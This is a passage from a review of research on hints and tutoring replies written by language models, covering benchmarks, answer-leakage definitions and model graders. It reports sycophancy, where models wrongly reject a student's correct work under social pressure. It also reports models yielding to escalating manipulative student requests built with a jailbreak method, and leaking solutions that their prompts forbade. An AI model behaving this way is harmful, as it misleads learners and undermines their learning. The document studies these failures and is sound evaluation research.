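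Four of the twelve students were frustrated when a general hint repeated something they already knew. Others knew what they wanted to do but couldn't write it in Python, so a description of the step didn't help them. General hints were also easy to misread. One student thought a hint about reading the file into a two-dimensional list described the final output, and only the code in the worked example cleared this up. All three hints that led students to do something wrong were general. Students noticed every bug in the hints' code.

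General hints did work for one kind of problem, programs that ran but did the wrong thing. If the student had overlooked a condition in the exercise, for example, a sentence pointing to it was usually enough. The right level of detail therefore depends on the kind of difficulty, and a tutor that always starts with vague advice will waste the time of a student who has only forgotten the syntax.

Overall, 77.78% of the hints that experts rated as good moved the student forward. Xiao and colleagues report that students misunderstood 1.43% and that 27.14% had no visible effect. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the safest reading is that about three quarters of the good hints worked.

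*Next-Step Hint Generation for Introductory Programming Using Large Language Models* (Roest, Keuning and Jeuring, 2023), whose rubric Tithi and colleagues later adapted for logic, had reported a similar lack of detail. Its tutor sent GPT-3.5 the exercise, the student's current code and a request of a sentence or two. In an evaluation by three students and two educators, the hints were sometimes misleading and lacked detail when students were close to finishing. Perhaps the problem left near the end is often too small and specific for a general hint to address.

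In the Java study, by contrast, several hints contained the exact solution although the prompts forbade it, and many listed every problem in the code when the prompt had asked for one. An instruction to hold back can therefore result in too much help or too little. A designer who tightens it after seeing a few leaked solutions may leave more students without a usable hint.

### Hints that respond to wrong answers

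Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, tested whether a model writes better hints for short factual science questions when it is given the student's wrong answers. They first scored 18 open-weight models on automatic measures of hint quality and chose Mistral-Small-24B. The model then wrote fixed sequences of four hints, prepared in advance, and adaptive sequences that took account of the learner's wrong answers as they came in.

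In one exchange, a learner was asked which kingdom *Candida* and *Trichophyton* belong to. The learner guessed "Worms", and the first hint pointed to the word "kingdom". The learner then guessed "Bacteria". The second hint mentioned familiar infections the organisms cause, such as athlete's foot, and the learner answered "Fungus".

Forty-one adults, most of them with a university degree, answered ten questions without hints, ten with fixed hints and ten with adaptive ones. They averaged 6.36 correct answers without hints, 7.61 with fixed hints and 7.88 with adaptive hints. The questions without hints always came first, so practice may account for part of the gain. Scores with the two kinds of hint were close, and the learners' satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly.

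Adaptive hints did help directly after a wrong answer, when 31% of them led to the right one, compared with 24% of fixed hints. But learners said that adaptive hints gave away the answer more often, 18% of the time against 15%. Jangra and Muresan suggest that the model wrote each adaptive hint without information about how many would follow, so it couldn't pace them. It tended to point directly to the answer, with clues like "The name starts with the letter A". Fixed sequences gave more background, which some learners preferred, while others just wanted to get the question right.

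Learners complained that some hints gave too little help and others gave too much. When the question asked for the energy needed to remove an electron from an atom, one hint only told them to think about removing an electron, and another said that the term involved "ionization". A short factual question leaves little room for a hint between these two because it has no long solution to divide into steps. Adapting hints to the student's work might be more useful for a proof or a program, where that work contains much more information than a wrong guess.

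The automatic measures would have been a poor substitute for the learners' judgments. A check for the answer's exact wording found only 7.5% of the hints that learners said gave the answer away. For example, when the answer was hydrogen, it missed "It is the first element on the periodic table". A language model doing the same check found 18%, but learners had not considered most of the hints it flagged to be giveaways.

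### Tested code, untested wording

Most of these hints came from models that are now well out of date. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Trustworthy AI Feedback*, Amiry and Bengtsson Svanstedt (2026) used the newer GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and put a software check between the model and the student. They worked with Ask-Elle, a tutoring system for Haskell that compares a student's partial program with model solutions and runs tests on it. If the program matches no model solution and has too many gaps to test, Ask-Elle cannot give useful feedback.

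In those cases, the new version asks a language model to fill the gaps while changing as little of the student's code as possible. Ask-Elle compiles and tests the result. If it fails, Ask-Elle sends the error messages back to the model, which has three attempts in all. The model writes a hint of two or three sentences only after the program passes, and the student never sees the finished program. This is close to the combined system that Tithi and colleagues recommended for logic, except that Ask-Elle tests a complete solution and never checks the hint.

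The two newer models produced a working program for 88% to 97% of 36 old student submissions, depending on the model and on what the prompt included. The hints still contained mistakes. One was a question about the kind of function `concatMap` expects as its second argument, but in Haskell the function is the first argument. Another included a variable that didn't exist in the student's code. A third began with an instruction to unpack the input pair, which gave away the first step.

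In each case, the hint could be wrong, badly fitted or too generous even when the code behind it was correct. The logic checker had the same limit. The thesis shows that newer models still make such mistakes, but not how often. The two authors themselves compared the hints in 62 blind trials, and only five people tried the tutor. Those five found the generated hints more useful than Ask-Elle's older feedback, and most felt the hints respected their own approach to the problem.

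### When students disagree with experts

In most of these studies, either an expert or a learner judged the hints. *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (Phung, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports both judgements on the same hints. In an online master's course in data science, 34 of 74 students asked for help with their Python assignments. GPT-4 received the student's program, its output and a corrected version, and wrote a short hint as a question. Students marked each hint as helpful or unhelpful. After the course, two experienced Python teachers rated the hints together and called a hint high-quality if it was correct, informative and easy to understand, and didn't give too much away.

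| | Experts: high quality | Experts: low quality |
|---|---|---|
| Student: helpful | 68 | 11 |
| Student: unhelpful | 37 | 23 |

Students found 65% of the high-quality hints helpful and 32% of the low-quality ones, so the experts' ratings helped predict the students' ratings. But more than a third of the hints that met all the experts' criteria didn't help the student who had asked.

Phung and colleagues looked for explanations of those 37 cases. In ten, the hint had the balance the experts wanted, but the student seemed to want more detail. In eight, the hint addressed a different problem from the one on the student's mind. In four, it added nothing to earlier hints. In two, it dealt with a small bug when the student's whole approach was flawed, and in another two it ignored the progress the student had made. The other eleven cases had no clear explanation.

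One student had to load several Excel files and combine them, and had written code that opened a single file. The hint asked whether the file path was correct, which was a fair question about the code, and the experts approved of it. But the student was worried about how to merge the sheets, and had typed a note about the problem before asking for the hint. The tutor didn't use these notes to write hints. When the researchers later added them to the prompt, the new hint dealt with the sheets.

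The researchers also added four criteria, including whether a hint addresses the student's main concern and whether it adds to earlier hints. Experts using the longer rubric rejected all 16 hints that had failed for one of these reasons. This was expected, because the researchers had written the new criteria with those failures in mind. They have not yet shown that the longer rubric doesn't also reject hints that students liked.

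A student's rating isn't a reliable measure of teaching quality either. The ten students who wanted more detail may have been stuck, or may have wanted the tutor to do the work. In the science study, learners were slightly more satisfied with hints that gave away the answer. By contrast, the school-age learners who helped design a programming tutor in the four-week study *Towards SocratiCode* (2026) preferred small hints and several attempts over an immediate solution. They were describing what they wanted from a tutor in general, which may differ from what a student wants with an assignment due.

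Experts do not always help students well. According to *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026), Phung's group later ran a tutor that let students ask an instructor for help when the generated hint wasn't enough, and the instructors' feedback was wrong or insufficient about half the time. These cases were probably harder than usual, since the model had already failed on them. Even so, a hint as good as an expert's may not be enough to help a student.

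Ratings of a hint's text are most reliable for faults that a knowledgeable rater can see in the hint and the student's work, such as a false statement or a missing reason. A low score for such a fault is good evidence against a hint. A high score is weaker evidence that a hint is good, because raters usually don't know what the student was trying to do or had already been told. They also can't tell whether the student will learn anything. Measuring that requires a later test without hints, which some experiments with generated hints have included.

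Even a rater who knew all this about one student could be wrong about how a hint would work for the next. In the study of four hint levels, two students received the same general hint, to filter the data for women before counting personality types. One reread the exercise, realised that it asked only about women, and added the missing condition. The other read the hint aloud, never went back to the exercise, and couldn't find the mistake.

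## Benchmarks that score tutoring replies

Most of the hints in the last two sections were written by models from 2024 or earlier, and rating a newer model's hints means recruiting experts again. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tutoring situations with a fixed scoring method, saves some of that work. Researchers can test each new model on it and compare the scores with those of older models.

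Most tutoring benchmarks use a similar method. Researchers cut off a conversation between a tutor and a student, usually just after the student has made a mistake. They give the model the conversation up to that point and instruct it to write the next turn as the tutor. Human annotators or a model grader, which is a language model that scores another model's replies against a rubric, then judge that turn. Every model continues the same conversations, so none gets easier students.

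### One reply to one mistake

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduced MRBench, which is built from 192 conversations about school mathematics, each ending with a student's mistake or confusion. Sixty involve real primary-school pupils. In the other 132, a human tutor taught a language model playing a student. Seven language models each wrote the tutor's next reply to every conversation. MRBench also includes an expert tutor's reply to each conversation and a novice's reply to the sixty with real pupils, for a total of 1,596 replies.

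Four annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer science labelled the replies on eight points. They judged whether a reply recognised the mistake, located it, revealed the final answer, gave correct and relevant guidance, made the next action clear, followed from what the student had said, sounded encouraging and sounded human. A tutor's score on each point is the percentage of its replies that got the desired label. The table shows the scores of two human tutors and two models on four of the points.

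| Tutor | Recognises the mistake | Keeps back the final answer | Gives correct guidance | Makes the next action clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 76 | 91 | 67 | 76 |
| Novice (60 conversations) | 43 | 80 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 53 | 76 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94 | 81 | 77 | 74 |

Withholding the answer doesn't by itself make a reply helpful. The novices' replies were often as short as "this is a good try", which doesn't reveal the answer but doesn't help the student either. GPT-4 revealed the answer in about 47% of its replies, often with a good explanation, so it scored well for guidance but badly for the next action, since it left the student little to do. That probably also explains why GPT-4 was weak on the next action in Abdulsalam and Aroyehun's comparison.

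The models recognised mistakes more often than the expert did, but this may partly reflect how experts talk. Maurya and colleagues discuss a reply consisting only of "24 x 10 = ?". It gives the student something to do, but under their rubric it contains no guidance. A tutor who asks one well-chosen question can therefore score lower than a model that explains everything.

According to *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025), a later, larger version of MRBench has 491 conversations, labeled on only four points, the same four that Abdulsalam and Aroyehun compared. The labels no longer cover whether the reply reveals the answer, so a model that gives away the whole answer loses points only indirectly, if the grader notices that the student has nothing left to do.

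The newest scores on these four points are for GPT-5. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, tested it on 1,000 situations from other collections. About 96% of its replies were factually correct, and two model graders then scored the correct ones. GPT-5, grading itself, found a clear next action in 76% of them, while a small grader trained on MRBench's human labels found one in only 20%. The researchers read the replies and found that GPT-5 often wrote out the full solution and the final answer. This fits the lower figure, and GPT-4 had the same fault.

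### Wider tests of teaching skill

*MathTutorBench* (2025) has separate tasks for knowledge of the subject, understanding of the student and skill in teaching. A reward model scores the open-ended tutoring replies. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, reports that this model learned to score replies that support the student above replies that give away the answer. Using a reward model is much cheaper than human annotation, but its scores are based on the assumption that withholding the answer is always better.

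*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,490 situations that experts wrote at the level of American high-school and Advanced Placement courses, which are university-level courses taken at school. In each one, the model must explain something to a confused student, give feedback on a student's work, or write a hint that keeps the student active. A model then grades the reply against a rubric specific to that situation. This makes the scoring more specific than MRBench's, because the rubric can include the misconception that a good reply should address.

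None of the 16 leading models tested in September 2025 scored above 56%, and all of them met fewer than 60% of the criteria for guiding, diagnosing and supporting students' reasoning. The Claude models did best on hints but trailed on explanations and feedback. An overall score hides this difference, which matters because a good explanation includes much that a good hint would leave out. These results are more than a year old and cover models that have since been replaced, so they are weak evidence of how current models would score.

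### Solving well and tutoring well

Benchmarks that test the same models on solving and tutoring can show how closely the two skills are related. In *Beyond Helpfulness*, Yao, Zheng and Li proposed a "teaching-over-solving" diagnostic, which combines a model's scores on solving tasks into one number and its scores on teaching tasks into another, then looks at the gap. They applied it to eight models with public MathTutorBench results. The correlation between the two numbers was 0.421, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and several models changed rank when sorted by teaching instead of solving. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation, by the usual calculation, runs from about −0.4 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive.

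*From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed comparison using KMP-Bench, which covers mathematics from kindergarten to grade 8. One part tests skills with checkable answers, such as solving a series of increasingly difficult problems. The other part uses dialogues cut off before a tutor's turn. The tested model is given a description of the student and a teaching principle to follow, such as questioning or feedback, and writes the next turn. A model grader compares this reply with the original tutor's turn, and the score is roughly how often the tested model's reply wins.

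| Model | Problems solved (%) | Tutoring replies, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 83.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.2 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 41.1 |

In the first row, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 91.2 is a percentage of correct answers, while its 41.1 is a win rate against another tutor, in which ties don't count as wins, so the two numbers don't show that it solves well and teaches badly. Gemini 2.0 Flash had also generated most of the material for the original dialogues, and it was the grader, so a win rate of 41.1 might just mean that it was about level with itself.

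Comparing models within each column is safer, and it still shows a gap between solving and tutoring. The two large Qwen models solved almost the same share of problems, but the one specialised for mathematics had only about half the other's win rate as a tutor. Llama-3.1-8B solved about half the problems and had the same win rate as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Among these models, all from early 2025 or before, skill at solving problems was a poor predictor of skill at tutoring. Shi and colleagues examined the faults in replies from models such as DeepSeek-V3. The most common was flawed scaffolding (32.5%), followed by tangential replies that did not address the student's need (25.8%).

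In some subjects, the best models now have little trouble solving the problems themselves. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars found in bridges and roofs, which engineering students learn to analyse in their first mechanics course. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0% of the problems, six models solved more than 90%, and the weakest solved 64.5%.

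The researchers also gave the models worked solutions that software had generated to look like students' work. When a solution contained one mistake, every model noticed it and named the step it was in at least 90% of the time. This rate is an upper bound on what to expect in practice, because the solutions were neatly typed and the mistake was nearly always in the first or second step.

A different test separated the models much more clearly. A student presented a correct solution but insisted it was wrong, saying that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed, and asked where the mistake was. Some models reported a mistake that didn't exist. On problems they had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct work 1.6% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 50.0% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems, the second-best result, but confirmed the correct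 work only 78.0% of the time. The researchers did not ask a neutral question about the same solutions, so some of these rejections may come from a general tendency to doubt correct work rather than from the student's insistence.

A hint can't fit a student's work if the tutor misjudges that work, so both tests check something a good hint depends on. But Apostolakis and colleagues graded only the verdict and the step number, so a model that wrote out the whole corrected solution would have got the same mark as one that asked a useful question about the step with the error.

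### What counts as giving the answer away

Benchmarks define answer leakage differently. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a student who has to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and asks, "Is x = 2?" A good tutor would have the student check by putting 2 into the equation, while a harmful one would reply that x is 5 and write out the derivation. Many real replies fall between these two. The table shows how four definitions would judge five possible replies. The definitions get stricter from left to right, and each also counts as leakage everything that the one to its left counts.

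| Reply | The stated answer | Also an equivalent form | Also the deciding calculation | Also a question that does the key step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, x = 5." | Leak | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| "No, x is half of 10." | No leak | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| "No. Subtract 5 from both sides and you have 3x = 15." | No leak | No leak | Leak | Leak |
| "No. What is 15 divided by 3?" | No leak | No leak | No leak | Leak |
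| "Put 2 in place of x. What does the left side come to?" | No leak | No leak | No leak | No leak |

The leakage rate for the same five replies is 20% under the loosest definition and 80% under the strictest. The fourth reply is the easiest to misjudge because it looks like the guiding question that tutors are supposed to ask, but it includes the result of the subtraction and shows that the next step is to divide, so answering it completes the exercise. The third reply states a fact outright but arguably gives away less, because the student still has to work out that the next step is to divide.

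MRBench uses the loosest definition. Its annotators looked for a final answer, whether right or wrong. Petukhova and colleagues say a tutor may sometimes share the answer to a substep, so the third reply would pass. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for mathematics problems with images, is even more generous about the current step. Its graders give a reply credit for correctly carrying out the operation the student needs now, and mark it down for going further. If subtracting 5 is the current step, the third reply would do well.

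The teachers in the study by Zhang and colleagues were stricter. In their comments, they treated giving away a key step as too much help, even if the tutor held back the final answer. One teacher objected to a tutor who used guiding questions to walk a student through every step after the student had offered to do the problem alone. By that standard, the fourth reply could easily be too much help.

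Leakage rates from different benchmarks are not comparable. Hazra and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B gave away answers in 37.9% of its replies to chemistry questions. GPT-4's rate in MRBench was 47%, but the two studies used different questions, graders and definitions of leakage.

As with the J ∨ K proof in the first section, which step is decisive depends on what the student was supposed to work out. The third reply does the whole exercise for the student if the lesson is about undoing an addition, but very little of it if the lesson is about turning a story into an equation.

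### Whether the help suits the moment

The assistance dilemma is about when to help. A confused student and a confident one need different things, and a benchmark that always penalises help can't account for this difference. *PEBBLE*, a small benchmark of simulated tutoring conversations, explicitly penalises over-helping when scoring each turn. MRBench's annotators always counted giving the final answer against the tutor, and MathTutorBench's reward model gives higher scores to replies that withhold it. A model can do well on such measures by being equally reserved with every student.

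Zhang and colleagues built TutorMoments to test this choice. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, released a preview of it in August 2026. It is based on 462 transcripts of one-to-one online tutoring, almost all in mathematics, for American pupils in grades 2 to 7 (roughly ages seven to thirteen). The tutors were trained volunteers and college students, and sessions averaged about 54 minutes.

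The researchers recruited 27 people with more than three years' experience teaching mathematics. These teachers read 122 of the transcripts and marked 1,536 key moments, where the tutor either made an important choice about how to help or should have made one. The tutor could choose scaffolding, which makes the work more accessible, or what the researchers call pushing for rigour, which makes the student think harder. For example, a tutor can push for rigour by asking the student to explain a correct answer, setting a harder problem, or stepping back while the student works alone.

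An average of 3.5 teachers then described each moment in their own words, covering what the situation called for, what the tutor did and how well it worked. A language model turned the descriptions into labels, and the majority label decided what each moment called for. This gave 738 moments for scaffolding and 260 for rigour. Zhang and colleagues left out the other 538, including those with a tied vote. The test uses all 260 rigour moments and a random 260 of the scaffolding moments.

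At each moment, the model being tested replaces the human tutor. It receives the whole transcript up to that moment and writes three turns, with a language model playing the student and replying after the first and second. This simulated student has a description of the real pupil's behaviour and misconceptions, and also has access to the rest of the real session. Zhang and colleagues call the five-turn continuation a replay.

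Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) gives an example in which a student can say "four fourths" but doesn't explain what it means. The human tutor stated the rule that a number over itself equals 1. In the replay, the model compared four fourths to a pizza cut into four pieces, and the simulated student concluded that it was one whole. The model's next questions were about 5/5 and then 2/5 + 3/5. The grader recorded this as scaffolding.

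### Three scores

The model grader describes what the tutor did in a replay and then answers three yes-or-no questions. Did the tutor scaffold? Did the tutor push for rigour? Did the tutor over-scaffold, meaning that the help was over-detailed for that moment? Zhang and colleagues calculate three scores from the answers, each between 0 and 1:

- **Appropriate scaffolding** is the share of scaffolding moments in which the tutor scaffolded without over-scaffolding.
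- **Appropriate rigour** is the share of rigour moments in which the tutor pushed for rigour without over-scaffolding.
- **Avoiding over-scaffolding** is the share of all moments in which the tutor did not over-scaffold.

Suppose a tutor goes through eight replays, four of each kind.

| Replay | The moment calls for | What the tutor does | Over-scaffolds? | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaffolding | Scaffolds | No | Yes |
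| 2 | Scaffolding | Scaffolds, then pushes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Scaffolding | Scaffolds | Yes | No |
| 4 | Scaffolding | Only pushes | No | No |
| 5 | Rigour | Pushes | No | Yes |
| 6 | Rigour | Only scaffolds | No | No |
| 7 | Rigour | Pushes and scaffolds | Yes | No |
| 8 | Rigour | Only scaffolds | Yes | No |

The tutor scores 2/4 = 0.50 for appropriate scaffolding and 1/4 = 0.25 for appropriate rigour. It avoids over-scaffolding in five of the eight replays, so its third score is 5/8 = 0.625. Replay 2 counts as appropriate although the tutor also pushed, because a tutor may reasonably scaffold and push within three turns. Replay 7 gets no credit for the right move because the tutor also over-scaffolds.

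### How the models did

Zhang and colleagues ran seven models with two prompts. The plain prompt only told the model to use what it knew about great tutoring. The prompt they call evaluation-aware explained the trade-off between scaffolding, over-scaffolding and pushing for rigour, and told the model to adjust to the student. In the table, the score before each arrow is from the plain prompt and the score after it is from the evaluation-aware prompt.

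| Tutor | Appropriate scaffolding | Appropriate rigour | Avoiding over-scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.615 → 0.858 | 0.208 → 0.831 | 0.462 → 0.896 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.573 → 0.831 | 0.085 → 0.792 | 0.437 → 0.913 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.727 → 0.896 | 0.223 → 0.712 | 0.546 → 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.723 → 0.885 | 0.158 → 0.646 | 0.598 → 0.817 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.269 → 0.773 | 0.046 → 0.531 | 0.173 → 0.665 |
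| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.485 → 0.712 | 0.088 → 0.492 | 0.379 → 0.623 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.181 → 0.738 | 0.023 → 0.404 | 0.188 → 0.598 |
| Human tutors | 0.458 | 0.182 | 0.496 |

With the plain prompt, every model pushed students appropriately in fewer than a quarter of the moments that called for it. GPT 5.5 did so in 4.6% of them and gave too much help in 83% of all replays. One better prompt raised its rigour score more than tenfold, so its low scores do not come from a lack of ability.

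The three scores also show when the models gave too much help. With the plain prompt, Opus 4.8 avoided over-scaffolding in 46.2% of all moments. It did so in at least 61.5% of the scaffolding moments, when the student needed support, because an appropriate reply there has to avoid over-scaffolding. The two kinds of moment are equally common, so it avoided over-scaffolding in at most 31% (2 × 46.2 − 61.5) of the rigour moments, when the student was ready for more. It therefore gave too much help in at least 69% of rigour moments and at most 38.5% of scaffolding moments. The same calculation gives a higher rate in rigour moments for every model except GPT 5.4 mini, whose scores don't show which rate is higher.

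Some of this difference comes from the definition, because a hint that is reasonable for a struggling pupil can be excessive for a confident one. The grader also knew what the teachers thought each moment needed. Even so, the pattern fits the account of chat models in the first section. In the plain-prompt replays, explanations and guiding questions made up much of what the models did, and the models asked guiding questions more often than the human tutors did.

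The evaluation-aware prompt raised every score, several of them by a large margin. But it describes the same behaviour that the grader looks for, so these results mainly show how well a model can follow an instruction about tutoring. The plain prompt is closer to what happens when a student asks a chatbot for help.

A tutor could also earn high scores without adapting to the student at all. A model that both scaffolded and pushed in every replay, without ever over-scaffolding, would score 1 on all three measures. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the mix of moves that a tutor used in the two kinds of moment. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far one distribution is from another:

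D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

Here P(i) is the share of move i in one kind of moment, and Q(i) is its share in the other. The divergence is 0 if the two mixes are identical. For example, suppose a tutor uses only two moves, hints and requests for reasons. If hints make up 80% of its moves in scaffolding moments and 50% in rigour moments, the divergence is 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms.

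The human tutors' divergence was about 0.18. With the plain prompt, GPT 5.5's was only 0.05, so it treated the two kinds of moment almost alike. Sonnet 4.6 adapted much more after the prompt changed, and its divergence rose from about 0.14 to more than 0.31. Opus 4.8's divergence barely changed, from between 0.17 and 0.18 to 0.18, although its rigour score quadrupled. Most likely, it began asking for more thinking in both kinds of moment.

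The models also pushed students in less varied ways. With the evaluation-aware prompt, most of them asked students to justify their answers about three to five times as often as the human tutors did. Ai2 notes that the human tutors used a wider range of moves and were much more likely to step back and let the student work alone. Stepping back may be the hardest move for a model to learn because it has to reply every time.

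### How far to trust the scores

The teachers often disagreed about what a moment called for. When more than one of them judged whether scaffolding was appropriate, they all agreed 68% of the time, compared with 63% for rigour. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement arose because teachers were thinking of slightly different points in the conversation, and that some reflects real differences in judgement. Either way, a model loses the point if it does what a thoughtful minority would have recommended. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible target, and small differences between the top models mean little.

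Every model beat the human tutors once it had the better prompt, but Ai2 warns against concluding that the models tutor better than people. The teachers had looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better, so the collection overrepresents the human tutors' mistakes but not the models'.

The rigour scores are the least certain because the grader identifies pushes for rigour less reliably than scaffolding. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the grader and one of the tutors tested. The simulated students tended to learn more easily than real children do, and a tutor looks more successful at pushing students if they always meet the challenge. TutorMoments covers text-based American school mathematics, and nobody has yet tested whether pupils learn more from tutors that score well on it.

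### When the student keeps pushing

TutorMoments gives the tutor only three turns with a cooperative student. Hazra and colleagues studied what happens when students press for something that would harm their learning. Their SafeTutors benchmark covers mathematics, physics and chemistry and sorts harm into eleven categories, such as doing the student's thinking, discouraging self-checking and helping students outsource their assignments. It has 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. Three model graders voted on whether each reply was harmful. The researchers tested ten open models, most of them from 2024, and GPT-5-mini.

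The most widely quoted result is that "pedagogical" failures rose from 17.7% for single questions to 77.8% in longer conversations. This figure covers only one of the eleven categories, the relationship between student and tutor, which includes trusting the tutor too much, depending on it and becoming emotionally attached to it. It does not measure answer leakage. Across all categories, the average harm rate rose by only about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. Harm from false or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%.

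These changes can't be attributed to length alone, because the longer conversations are not continuations of the single questions. Hazra and colleagues wrote the longer conversations using a method other researchers had developed to get chat models to break their safety rules. The student begins with an ordinary problem and makes each request slightly more manipulative than the last. Hazra and colleagues also discarded questions that did not seem likely to lead to poor tutoring, so none of the rates describe normal use.

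The category closest to over-detailed help covers tutors that let students skip the thinking or hand over an assignment. The open models already did badly here on single questions, so they had little room to get worse. GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested, did much better at first, but its harm rate in this category then rose from 16% to 76% in physics, from 26% to 81% in chemistry and from 50% to 90% in mathematics.

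## Whether a language model can grade hints

Most of the scores in the last section came from model graders. GPT-5 graded its own tutoring, three models voted on whether a reply was harmful, and Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether a tutor had pushed a student to think harder. Model graders let researchers score thousands of replies, but the scores are useful only if they match the scores that people who know how to teach would give.

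The scoring method alone can greatly change a result. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) scored the same 2,250 conversations, in which a model tried to correct a student's misconception in mathematics, using strict matching, number extraction, and a model grader calibrated against human judgements. The share of conversations counted as successful ranged from 42.1% to 81.3% across the three methods.

### Two graders, both one point off

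Suppose an expert and two model graders score six hints from 1 to 4 for the quality of the reason they give.

| Hint | Expert | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank correlation with the expert | | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted kappa with the expert | | 0 | 0.57 |

Both graders are one point off the expert's score on every hint. Grader A's average matches the expert's and Grader B's is a point too high, but B is far more useful because it puts the hints in the expert's order. Subtracting a point from each of B's scores would reproduce the expert's. A gives the expert's best and worst hints the same score, so no adjustment to its scores can separate them.

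Rank correlation replaces each score with its rank among that rater's scores and measures how closely the two raters' rankings match. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. A rater's generosity doesn't affect it, so B gets a 1.

Weighted kappa does count generosity. In its quadratic form, each disagreement counts as the square of its size:

κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

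The average squared disagreement is 1 for both graders. The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared gap when every expert score is paired with every grader score. For grader B this is 7/3, so kappa is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. For grader A it is 1, so kappa is 0.

Kappa is hard to interpret when almost all the scores are the same. If nearly every hint deserves a 4, two raters will mostly agree by chance, and a few disagreements can pull kappa down sharply.

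A tutor's score can also be misleadingly high if random choices would score well. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) rated a model's teaching decisions from −1 to +1 in 2,000 scenarios. The model scored +0.37 for choosing an approach suited to the subject, but the scoring rewarded so many options that a random choice would have earned about +0.25. The model beat chance by 0.13 on that decision and by 0.04 on how to structure support for the student.

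### The grader in the logic study

Tithi and colleagues gave a language model the rubric their two experts used to grade the logic hints. The table compares the model's scores with the experts' scores.

| Criterion | Experts' mean | Grader's mean | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.90 | 3.81 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Clarity | 3.09 | 2.92 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Justification | 2.24 | 2.39 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
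| Subgoaling | 1.66 | 2.47 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

On consistency, clarity and justification, the grader's average scores are close to the experts', but it agrees with them only moderately on individual hints. The experts' rank correlation with each other was at least 0.90 on these criteria. A grader like this can probably show that one large set of hints gives better reasons than another, but it isn't reliable enough to pick out the bad hints in a set. Its kappa of 0.30 for consistency is low partly because most hints scored close to 4, but the experts reached 0.85 on the same criterion, so the narrow range of scores doesn't fully explain it.

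On subgoaling, the grader's scores had no statistically significant correlation with the experts' and averaged 0.81 points higher, on a scale with only three points between worst and best. The grader also ranked subgoaling slightly above justification, reversing the order of the two weakest criteria. A developer who relied on it would have missed that the hints' worst fault was leaving out how a step fits into the plan. Lowering every score by 0.81 would correct the average, but the scores would still not distinguish a good subgoal explanation from a missing one, just like Grader A's.

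The rubric's wording may be part of the cause. The subgoaling criterion is whether a hint explains how the step "will help work on other statements". The hint for J ∨ K told the student that F could simplify line 4. A literal reader might count this as help with another statement, although the hint doesn't explain why the student needs ¬H. The experts and instructor whose discussions produced the rubric probably shared an understanding of the criterion that its one-sentence definition doesn't fully express. The two experts also agreed least on subgoaling.

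Tithi and colleagues do not name the grader model, so readers can't tell whether DeepSeek-V3 was grading its own hints. Their result is from 2025, and graders have probably improved since. *SocraticRepair* (2026) tests a tutor that helps students debug programs. The model grader's kappa with a human rater was 0.83 for whether a reply disclosed the solution too early, 0.81 for technical correctness, and 0.66, the lowest, for whether the feedback adapted to the student. But the rater was one third-year computer science student who scored only 40 replies, so these figures don't show how well the grader would agree with an experienced teacher.

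### What TutorMoments' grader catches and misses

Zhang and colleagues tested their grader on the original tutoring sessions. The grader described each moment, broke the description into short statements, and turned these into yes-or-no labels. The researchers compared these labels with ones made in the same way from the teachers' descriptions. They wrote the prompts using one part of the data and tested the grader on the rest.

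Three measures are standard for yes-or-no labels:

- **Precision** is the share of the grader's yes answers that the teachers confirm.
- **Recall** is the share of the teachers' yes answers that the grader finds.
- **F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

A grader that almost never says yes can have perfect precision, and one that always says yes has perfect recall, so neither measure is enough by itself. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on the held-out data:

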